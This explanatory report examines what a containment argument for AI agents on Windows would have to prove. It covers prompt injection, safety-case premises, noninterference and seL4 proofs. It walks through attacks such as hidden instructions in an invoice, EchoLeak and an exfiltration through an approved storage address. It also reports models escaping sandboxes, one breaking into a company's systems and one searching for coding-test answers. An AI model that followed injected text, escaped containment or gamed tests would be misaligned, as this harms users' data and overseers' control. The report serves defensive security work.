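# Security assurance for AI agents in consumer operating systems: what a containment argument would have to show

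## What is an AI agent in an operating system, and what would it mean to contain it?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps on a computer, such as opening files or running commands. Unlike a chat assistant, which produces text for a person to read, an agent works with the person's own files and programs until a task is finished. An operating system is the software that starts programs and shares a computer's memory, files and devices among them. Makers of operating systems have begun to build in support for agents. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft introduced an agent called Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps to update documents, sort files or send email.

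In the same announcement, Microsoft warned that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to send out private data or install malware. To address this, Microsoft runs agents inside a restricted space. This approach is called containment, which means limiting an agent's access in ways that hold regardless of what the model outputs. Security assurance means showing, with evidence, that those limits hold.

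### The agent's loop

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a short one from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants. A tool is a program the agent can call, for instance to write a file, search the web or run a command. Ordinary software surrounding the model, known as the runtime, makes these calls.

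Pirch and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime first gathers what the model will need, including the request, the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. It passes all this to the model as a list of messages, and the model returns text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, which here fetches the forecast, and adds the result to the list. The model then receives the longer list and produces the next step, which is to write the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the number of steps reaches a fixed maximum. An agent that works through the screen uses the same loop with different tools. The runtime adds a screenshot to the list, the model returns a click or a keystroke, and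 a new screenshot shows the result.

The model only outputs text, which other software turns into actions, so something outside the model can block an action before it happens. A weakness of the loop is that everything the agent reads goes into the same list as the user's request.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection exploits that weakness through text in a document, on a web page or on a screen that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. For example, if a user asks an agent to sort a folder of downloads and one of the PDFs contains a sentence addressed to the agent, that sentence reaches the model in the result of a tool call, a few lines below what the user typed.

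A language model processes the whole list as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes what should come next. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the user, and developers train models to give those parts more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that unusual wording can overcome. Databases once had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. The language models in general use have no separate channel for data, so a model summarising a letter has to take in the request and the letter together.

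Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Such agents often include written security guidance for the model about injected commands. The researchers classify this guidance as suggestion, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. They chose these agents because people run them on their own machines and freely add third-party extensions, so the specific failures they found do not carry over to Windows. The shared-context problem, however, affects any agent that gives one model both the user's request and a stranger's document.

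### What the operating system controls

The model cannot reliably distinguish commands from content, so the operating system has to enforce the limits on what the agent can do. A few terms describe how the operating system divides up a computer.

A *process* is a running program with its own area of memory. Each process runs under a *user account*, the identity the system checks when the process requests access to a resource. A *permission* is a rule that lets an account use a resource in a particular way, such as reading a folder without changing it. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It controls the memory and hardware, and a process has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. A *session* holds the desktop, clipboard and running programs that belong to one sign-in, and a single PC can run several sessions at once. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer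 inside a real one. It has its own kernel, so a program that compromises that kernel has still not reached the real computer's kernel.

An agent's *workspace* is the set of files, programs, session and network destinations it is allowed to use. *Escalation* means gaining access or authority beyond what the workspace grants. *Exfiltration* means sending data to someone not authorised to have it. An agent can exfiltrate data without escalating. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a letter and send email can leak the letter using only the access it already has.

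Permissions on a desktop computer mainly protect one account from another, and do much less to protect people from programs they have started themselves. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program normally inherits the permissions of the account that launched it, as does anything the program launches, including command interpreters such as PowerShell. An agent that needs one spreadsheet can therefore also open tax returns, family photographs and other programs' settings files. People have long accepted this for conventional software, whose maker fixed its behaviour in advance, but an agent's behaviour is determined while it runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents often generate new code for each prompt, and gives this as the reason to deny them the full authority of the user's session.

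### Why a home computer is harder

In a company, administrators choose the software, set the rules and monitor for problems. Microsoft's plans for agents rely on these administrators. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, they will soon be able to use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's devices, to add their own restrictions to those chosen by an agent's developer. A household has no such administrator, so only the developer's restrictions apply unless the owner steps in.

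The owner of a home PC is usually also its administrator. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn on the Windows setting that lets agents run in their own space. The setting then applies to every account on the device, so one family member can decide for the others.

Home computers also store private files alongside untrusted ones. Microsoft's preview let agents request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents and Downloads. Files from strangers arrive in Downloads, and Documents holds much of what an attacker would want. An agent with access to both can read hostile text and private data during the same task.

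Windows can ask the user for consent before an agent opens those folders, but that user set the task and wants it done. No colleague or security team reviews the request separately.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Preventing prompt injection, making the model behave well, and limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do are separate aims, and evidence that a system achieves one is weak evidence that it achieves the others.

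Prevention is the attempt to stop hostile text from taking control of an agent. Developers train models to disregard instructions inside documents, and security software scans what agents read. Microsoft offers this kind of protection to both home users and companies through Defender, its antivirus program. A falling attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal, indicates progress.

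An agent can do harm even with no attacker present. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of 7 October 2026, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's configuration. It may then conclude that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the site. That change is a reasonable way to complete the task, but it exceeds the authority the developer meant to give.

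Containment assumes that prevention or good behaviour has already failed. In the website example, the agent would have permission to read the server configuration but not to write to it, so an attempt to alter it should fail whatever led the model to try. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft writes, and it keeps the access policy outside the agent's control so that the agent cannot grant itself more access. Microsoft says only that the containment environment "is designed to" prevent the forbidden operation, so testing has to establish whether it does.

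The usual way to test containment is to assume a *compromised agent*, one whose every action an attacker chooses. This assumption is harsh, but it removes the need to estimate how often prompt injection works and covers other ways an attacker could take control. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, according to Pirch and colleagues. An agent that installs one of these may come under an attacker's control without reading any injected text.

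A security engineer who knows that a model resists 99 attacks in 100 still doesn't know what happens after one succeeds. A strong container doesn't make the model harder to fool, and it doesn't prevent harm inside the workspace. For example, an agent with permission to change the Pictures folder can delete every photograph in it without exceeding its limits.

A claim that an agent "runs in a container" also needs to specify what remains outside. Developers can use Microsoft's system to contain the whole agent, or only its add-ons, its tools or the code that the model writes. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one pattern in which the agent runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The code is then subject to restrictions that may not apply to the agent's runtime.

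### Older ideas about untrusted programs

Computer scientists worked on this problem half a century before language models. In a 1972 computer security planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks each attempt a program makes to use a resource. He set three requirements: the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor, the monitor must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

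Pirch and colleagues apply the same thinking to agents, comparing the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel that should supervise it. All four agents they studied enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may also be able to reach the file-access check. Microsoft tries to meet Anderson's first requirement by holding its policy outside the agent. The requirement that the enforcement code be small is much harder to meet on a consumer system, because Windows has many millions of lines of code and nobody can analyse all of it.

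Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addresses a different problem, whether a program can be prevented from passing on data it is allowed to read. Lampson listed leaks that need no forbidden access to files. A service might encode a customer's secrets in the bill it sends, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can time the changes. Total isolation would close these channels but rule out most useful programs. Agents face the same difficulty, since even the one with the weather spreadsheet needs a connection to the outside world.

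*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, contains the best-known statement of the principle of *least privilege*: a program should run with the fewest privileges that its job requires. Microsoft has adopted the principle for agents, and adds that their privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a calculator or a music player, because a developer can list in advance what those programs need, whereas an agent receives its job when the user types it. In *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a second post of 7 October 2026, Microsoft acknowledges that an agent's containment needs can change with every prompt and tool call.

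### Windows from October 2025 to October 2026

On 16 October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for local files and *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session in which an agent runs under its own account. Both were experimental, and the Windows setting that enables them was off by default. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), the company began releasing Copilot Actions on 17 November to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, everywhere except the European Economic Area.

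On 2 June 2026 Microsoft introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a layer of Windows that applies a declared access policy to agents and the code they run. Developers of any agent can build on it. MXC became generally available for Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and GitHub Copilot already work with it. The article also reports that Microsoft has left for later the Intune policies and the identity controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's.

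The release of MXC does not mean that the two earlier features, the agentic setting and Copilot Actions, have left preview. Microsoft's support page still described both as previews in late June 2026. Copilot Actions now looks more like a discontinued experiment than a finished product. In *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Microsoft says it is closing Copilot Labs and its experiments as accounts move to a new version of Copilot, a process that began on 18 August 2026. The notice does not name Copilot Actions, but Microsoft launched it as a Copilot Labs feature. Geek Rewind, a how-to site, reports that Microsoft has removed Copilot Actions from Copilot on Windows, though Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed this. Microsoft's posts of 7 October described acting on a user's behalf as something Copilot "will be able to" do.

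Microsoft does not seem to have announced a general release of agent workspace. MXC includes a type of container that also gives an agent its own account and session, and Clubic describes agent workspace as an earlier, separate step. It is unclear whether the new container replaces agent workspace or will exist alongside it. The containment that Windows offers as a finished product in October 2026 reaches home users through agents whose developers have adopted MXC.

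## What would a containment argument have to claim?

Microsoft says its containment environment "is designed to" prevent a forbidden operation, which describes an intention. Showing that the operation will fail in practice requires a structured argument that links the design, the code and the test results to an exact statement of what the agent cannot do. Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns accidents.

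*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car and healthcare industries later adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their frameworks for managing AI model risks.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a proof. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Large claims divide into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, forming a tree. The case also has to state the assumptions it rests on, such as that the processor works as its manual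 describes.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step in the tree to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. This usually takes an extra claim. Suppose a team shows that an agent cannot reach a private folder by any of three routes. To conclude that the agent cannot reach the folder at all, the team must also show that there is no fourth route. Bloomfield and Rushby call this extra claim a side claim, and it needs its own evidence.

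A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 collection of model arguments, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a working escape from the container. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the testers used last year's version of Windows, their results may not apply to this year's.

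### Why "we tested it and it is sandboxed" is not enough

A vendor could truthfully say that it has tested its agent and that the agent runs in a sandbox, a mechanism that restricts what a program can access. But this statement doesn't specify an attacker, a version, or which parts of the agent the sandbox covers, so nobody could say what finding would disprove it.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to judge the testing half. Evidence for a claim should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they discuss divides the difference between those two likelihoods by their sum, so that worthless evidence scores 0 and the strongest possible evidence scores 1. Suppose testers try fifty known attacks and all of them fail. If the container is sound, that result has a likelihood of perhaps 0.99. If the container has a flaw that none of the fifty attacks touches, the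 likelihood is still, say, 0.9. The score is 0.09 divided by 1.89, or about 0.05. If a flawed container would survive a longer search by people with the source code only one time in five, surviving that search would score about 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend putting numbers on most evidence, but they think the comparison is worth making informally.

Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that recent safety cases for AI models tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and that testing is one step among many.

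The word "sandboxed" needs the same scrutiny. Pirch and colleagues report that IronClaw, one of the four open-source agents they studied, runs tools in a sandbox that limits their access to files and allows connections only to approved addresses. The sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly, but not tools that it reaches through an MCP server, a program that connects agents to outside services using a common protocol. An attacker therefore has a reason to look for a tool outside the sandbox.

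### The top claim

A containment argument should end in a claim precise enough for someone to refute:

> In the specified configurations, an agent cannot read, change or send anything beyond what its workspace permits, even if the specified attacker chooses every action it takes.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates arguments that an AI system is unable to cause harm from arguments that it can be trusted and arguments that it is under control. The claim above is an argument about control, since it assumes neither that the agent is unable to cause harm nor that it can be trusted.

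Lee and colleagues write that traditional safety cases suit AI systems badly, because developers discover a model's abilities after training and its behaviour varies with the prompt. Assuming that the agent is compromised also avoids this problem, because a containment case then doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour. Most of what it still has to show concerns ordinary software that enforces written rules.

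A containment claim needs to specify the attacker, because a stranger who can plant a sentence in a PDF has different capabilities from someone who has written an add-on for the agent. It also needs to specify the configuration. Two Windows PCs can differ in operating system version, container type, access policy and the agent itself, so a claim about "Windows" would cover machines that nobody has examined.

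The claim covers only actions "beyond what its workspace grants", so an agent with permission to read the whole disk and contact any address would satisfy it easily. The argument therefore also has to show that the grant is reasonable. The claim leaves out some harms, including damage to files that the agent is allowed to change and attempts to slow the computer down. A vendor that wants to promise protection against those has to claim it separately.

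### Six premises and what would refute them

The argument for the top claim needs six premises.

1. *Every route by which the agent acts passes through the boundary.* One file access or network connection that escapes the policy check would refute this. Pirch and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which a malicious add-on redirects a trusted tool's name to a different program. The agent appears to use the approved tool while running the attacker's.

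2. *The agent's permissions are no wider than its task.* A reviewer can refute this by removing a permission and finding that the task still succeeds. An add-on that summarises documents, in one of Pirch and colleagues' examples, should not be able to send network requests without explicit authorisation.

3. *Nothing inside the boundary can break or bypass it.* A working escape would refute this, whether it exploits a flaw in the kernel or lets the agent edit its own access policy.

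4. *Data the agent may read cannot leave by an unauthorised route.* Testers can place a marked file in the workspace and look for its contents elsewhere. If the contents reach anyone whom the policy excludes, the premise is false. Lampson's 1973 note warned that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. It offered a cheaper aim for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much data a hidden channel can carry.

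5. *Safeguards that rely on people work at a stated rate.* If a vendor states that users refuse nine harmful requests in ten, a study in which they refuse five in ten would refute it. If the vendor states no rate, the case cannot count on the safeguard at all.

6. *What the testers examined is what runs.* A difference in the Windows build, the policy, the agent's runtime or its add-ons would refute this, and would cast doubt on the test results behind the other premises. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update an AI model without the knowledge of the company whose product uses it. For containment, a new model matters less than a new runtime or a changed default setting, since the case already assumes the worst of the model.

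These premises need different kinds of evidence. Premises 1, 3 and 4 state that something can never happen, so one counterexample refutes them, but even a long run of failed attacks does not prove them. Reviewers can check the premises about permissions and versions more directly, by comparing the agent's permissions with what the task needs, and the installed build with the tested one. The premise about people needs a measurement, and it also affects the wording of the top claim. Where a limit depends on a user's refusal, the vendor has to claim a probability rather than say that something "cannot" happen, because even a safeguard that works nine times in ten sometimes fails.

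The first, third and fourth premises are harder to support than their equivalents in a safety case because an intelligent attacker may be working against them. An attacker may learn when a system is inspected and strike between inspections, whereas metal fatigue in an aircraft doesn't adapt to the maintenance schedule. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and the long record of safety cases in nuclear power is only indirect support for using them against attackers.

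The argument also needs a side claim that the six premises are enough. They might not be if an agent keeps notes between tasks. Suppose an agent reads a tax return during one task and saves some figures in its memory. A later task gives it network access but no access to the tax return, and it sends the figures out. The data has leaked even though the agent stayed within its workspace both times. Lampson's rules for confinement began with the requirement that a program keep nothing from one call to the next, which few people would accept in a personal assistant. A containment argument therefore has to cover the notes, either as a route under premise 4 or in an added premise about memory.

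### How doubts add up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six premises. If the premises are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

The six premises are probably not independent, since a single flaw in the Windows kernel could defeat premises 1, 3 and 4 together. A second calculation works without independence, because the probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. If each has a 5% chance of being false, that sum is 30%, so the probability that all six are true is at least 70%. It can't exceed 95%, which it would reach only if the premises were always all true or all false. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind the lower bound, but their inequality holds without it.

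If the reviewer also has 95% confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, the figures fall to about 70% assuming independence and at least 65% without that assumption. Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence needed in each part of a seven-part fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the fragment, each part needed about 99.3%. They expected this to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the fragment was only a small part of the full case.

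A confidence of 74% means that the reviewer sees roughly one chance in four that at least one premise is false. It is not the share of attacks that the container stops. If a premise is false, an attacker who finds the fault may succeed every time.

The exact figure deserves little weight. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. The arithmetic is more useful for deciding which premise to work on next. If five premises are at 99%, one is at 60%, and all are independent, joint confidence is 57%. Raising the five strong premises to 100% would increase it only to 60%. A vendor may be in this position if it keeps testing its kernel while nobody has measured how users respond to approval requests.

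### What "watertight" could mean

In *BP*, a paper about the fine print of formal proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) list three possible meanings of "secure". A system might withstand the attacks actually carried out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack that is feasible for someone with specified powers. They suggest that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack. The top claim covers only resistance to an attacker with specified powers.

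Computer scientists have an exact way to state such a promise, called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, represented a computer as a machine that receives commands from various users and shows each of them some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing all of the first group's commands would never change what anyone in the second group sees. In symbols, let *G* be the first group, *u* any member of the second, and *w* any sequence of commands from all the users. Noninterference requires, for every *u* and every *w*:

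*view*(*u*, *w*) = *view*(*u*, *w* without the commands of *G*)

"Users" can include programs. In one possible history, an agent opens a spreadsheet, a mail program checks for new messages, the agent writes a temporary file, and the mail program lists the inbox. To test for interference, we delete the agent's two steps and replay the rest. The agent does not interfere with the mail program if the inbox listing stays the same and if deleting the agent's steps from every other possible history also leaves the mail program's results unchanged.

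This definition can express all three verbs in the top claim. An agent that changes a file or sends a message affects what someone else can see. When an agent reads, someone else's commands affect what the agent sees. If deleting every command that created or edited a tax return could never change what the agent sees, the agent cannot learn what the return contains.

Strict noninterference would make an agent useless, because the agent could not even show the user a finished spreadsheet. *Formalization of security*, a 2026 survey of machine-checked proofs, describes a more flexible version called intransitive noninterference, which allows information to flow through specific channels. For example, an agent might be able to reach the internet only through a filter. But the definition restricts which channels exist, not what passes through them, so it would not stop an agent from leaking a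 letter by permitted email.

Goguen and Meseguer also acknowledged that their method does not address how a system identifies its users, or how someone might work out a secret from information they are allowed to have. They divided the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets them. Only the proof is purely mathematical. A proof could therefore show that Windows enforces an agent's permissions without showing that those permissions suit the task.

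### The seL4 proofs and their assumptions

The best-known attempt to prove such properties of real software is the verification of seL4, which the seL4 Foundation describes as a microkernel and not an operating system. A microkernel does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and processor time, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its code behaves exactly as its specification describes. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

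In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved that the kernel controls the flow of information between the programs it separates. Their proof applied to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, while earlier proofs of this kind had not covered the code itself. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, published in 2015, reports that the information-flow proof took 27,756 lines and roughly 51 person-months. That work built on the earlier proof of correctness, which required separate effort.

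The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, while developers have found small defects in every class of its unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. The foundation is describing its own product, and the verified code is small and heavily tested. Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of code within one project is good evidence that the proofs prevent errors that ordinary development misses.

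seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. They assume that the hardware works correctly and that about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors contain no mistakes. They leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or behave properly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program learns something by measuring how long operations take. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, a 2023 paper that works on closing this gap, adds that the existing information-flow proofs rely on a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed turns on the processor. Home computers don't normally share out their time so rigidly.

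Attackers can exploit a false assumption without finding any error in the proof. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which alter a cell of computer memory without writing to it. In earlier formal models, only a write to a cell could change it. A proof based on such a model remains logically correct after a row-hammer attack, but the real computer no longer matches the model. Murray and van Oorschot conclude that a proof is valuable because it lets reviewers set aside thousands of lines of code and focus on the assumptions.

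No comparable proof covers a whole consumer operating system, and size is the most obvious reason. At the rate of seL4's information-flow proof, ten million lines of code would take about 4,800 person-years, even if the difficulty per line did not grow with the system. Before starting, someone would need to formally specify what all that code should do. On a home PC, the proof would also have to cover the drivers for graphics cards, network adapters and other devices with direct access to memory. Every update could invalidate part of the result. Researchers who have proved something about large consumer software have generally worked with a simplified version. *Formalization of security* mentions a proof of a form of noninterference for a core model of the Firefox browser, which is much smaller than Firefox.

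A vendor could instead prove something about a small component that everything else depends on, such as the layer that keeps virtual machines apart. That would strongly support premise 3, but it would not support premises 2 and 5 at all, and premise 6 would still need attention. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns seL4 users that downloading the kernel does not mean they have a verified one, because the proofs hold only for certain configurations. Building on a verified kernel also does not make the rest of a system verified.

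"Watertight" therefore can't mean certain, even for seL4. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a standard that a vendor could meet, called indefeasibility. The vendor has to search thoroughly for doubts, resolve every credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and consciously accept those that remain. A case fails this standard if the vendor knows about a doubt and has ignored it.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

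The people who write an assurance case usually work for the company that wants to release the product. They set out to show that it is safe and may read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this concern is natural. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve decisions already taken. They also discuss a criticism from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that developers gather evidence about risks throughout development when they build a proper safety case, so Greenblatt's objection applies to cases written at the end.

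Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to make the search for defeaters part of the case. A second team can write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For an agent on Windows, that team would try to show that a compromised agent can escape containment. Its job is easier than the first team's, because one strong defeater is enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the challengers come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

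The search for defeaters can become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, published in 2025, warns that without a systematic method, the search can suffer from the same confirmation bias and depend too much on individual reviewers' expertise. Counting resolved defeaters doesn't solve this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, a 2024 study, describes a proposal to express confidence as the share of identified defeaters that have been resolved, and notes that other researchers have found limitations in it. A team that identifies three defeaters and resolves them all scores 100%, while a team that resolves forty-five out of fifty scores 90%, even though the second team has probably learned more about its product.

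How a vendor treats unresolved doubts is a better sign of whether its case is serious. Under the rules Barrett and colleagues apply, if investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a defeater, the affected claim and every claim above it are unsupported. For example, if nobody can establish whether a helper program on Windows acts for the agent outside the container, premise 1 and the top claim are both unsupported. The vendor can investigate further, remove the helper, or narrow the claim to configurations without it.

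## Which attackers must the argument cover?

The top claim of a containment argument is that the system is protected against a "specified attacker", so someone has to specify that attacker. Security engineers do this through threat modelling: working out who might attack a system, where they could start and what they could reach.

An analyst begins by listing the assets, the things an attacker might want to read, change or destroy. On a home PC these include tax returns, saved passwords and the accuracy of the household's records. The analyst then lists the entry points, where material from outside gets in, and the trust relations, where one component accepts what another gives it without checking. For example, a network filter may pass any message sent to an approved address. Finally, the analyst lists what the attacker can and cannot do at the start. An attacker might be able to plant text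 in a file but not run a program, for instance. With these lists, the analyst can trace the attacker's material from each entry point through the trust relations until it reaches an asset or a control stops it. If it reaches an asset, the vendor has to fix that path or admit the risk.

Entry points are easy to miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the agent read a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Whoever wrote the file could therefore run commands before the user answered. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user accepts.

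### Four places an attack can start

*An attacker who writes a document or web page* controls only its text and can do harm only by influencing the model that reads it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, in which the attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The agent already has the access it needs, so this kind of attacker mainly tests premise 2, on how broad the agent's permissions are, and premise 4, on data leaving. The attacker also tests premise 5 if the vendor relies on the user to refuse a request that the attacker has worded.

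*The supplier of a malicious connector or skill* can deliver code as well as text. A connector links an agent to an app or service, and a skill is a package of instructions and code that extends what the agent can do. Premise 1 fails if either one acts outside the boundary. By default, Microsoft's preview confines connectors registered with Windows to the agent workspace, while Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs local connectors outside its virtual machine. Premise 6 may also fail, because a connector hosted on someone else's server can change at any time after the user approves it, as Anthropic points out.

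*Malware already running under the user's account* has much of the access that containment should deny to the agent, and it can tamper with the agent itself. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resuming a saved session that contained a forged record, all three loaded the record as a message from the user. Malware makes premise 6 harder to support because it can change the runtime or the policy after testing. It also attacks the boundary from outside, which premise 3 does not cover.

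*The model itself* can exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an evaluation sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. The argument relies mostly on premises 2 and 3 to cover this case.

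### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the Downloads folder and file an electricity invoice in Documents. A fraudster wrote the invoice and hid instructions for the agent in white text on a white background. The agent runs in the Windows preview that Microsoft documented in late 2025, and its network filter lets it reach one cloud storage service.

The filing task needs two folders, but Microsoft's preview grants read and write access to six. Users can choose always allow, ask every time or never allow for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders. A user who allows the filing therefore also gives the agent access to Pictures, Videos, Music and Desktop. The agent's account can also open any folder available to everyone who signs in to the PC, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

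Several trust relations connect the invoice to these assets. The runtime carries out the model's tool calls, and Windows accepts file requests from the agent's account once the user has consented. The network filter lets through anything sent to the storage service, and the user believes the agent's report of what it did. The fraudster can write text in a PDF and open an account with the same storage service, but cannot run a program on the PC.

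The agent opens the invoice to find its date, and the hidden text is added to the messages the model receives. From this point, the analyst assumes that the fraudster chooses every tool call. The shortest attack is to have the agent read a tax return in Documents and upload it to the fraudster's storage account.

Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to the address through which programs use Anthropic's services, and Willison (2026) describes how a firm called Prompt Armor exploited this. The attack gave the agent the attacker's access key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The designers had assumed that an approved address leads only to approved recipients. Anthropic writes in its account of such an attack that it added a check inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's session token.

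Other paths lead to different assets and need different controls:

| Asset | Path from the invoice | Control that should stop it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns in Documents | The agent uploads them to the fraudster's account at the approved service | Access to only the files the task needs; a filter that checks the account as well as the address | A marked file in Documents, and a search for its contents in accounts the testers control |
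| Family photographs | The agent deletes or overwrites them | Read-only or no-delete access; backups | Attempts to delete from the agent's account; a trial restoration |
| Passwords stored elsewhere in the user's profile | The agent runs code that exploits a flaw in Windows | A separate account, container or virtual machine | A long search for escapes by people who can run any code inside the boundary |
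| The user's own session | The agent leaves a program on the Desktop and the user opens it | A rule against creating programs; a warning at launch | Attempts to create every type of file that can run; the measured share of users who heed the warning |
| Later tasks | The agent copies the instructions into its saved notes | Notes that expire or need the user's approval | Tests that run over several sessions |
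| The user's money | The agent changes the payment details on an older, genuine invoice | Read-only access to files already in Documents | Attempts to alter existing files; a comparison with the originals |

The paths to the photographs and the money stay inside the workspace, so the top claim does not cover them. Claude Cowork partly addresses this with a folder setting that lets the agent read and write but not delete. On Windows, Microsoft says process isolation in MXC can restrict code to the files and network domains named in a policy. A policy that named only domains would not have stopped the Cowork upload, because the upload went to an approved domain.

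### Why assume that the attacker has full control?

Estimating risk instead by multiplying the harm by how often hidden text succeeds could be misleading, because that rate depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine work but contained instructions to send out a file of credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. These tests used different set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a risk estimate based on the lowest could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

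Even the lowest rate leaves many victims if the attack is easy to repeat. If a fraudster sends the invoice to 100,000 people whose agents each read it once, a success rate of 0.1% yields about 100 hijacked agents.

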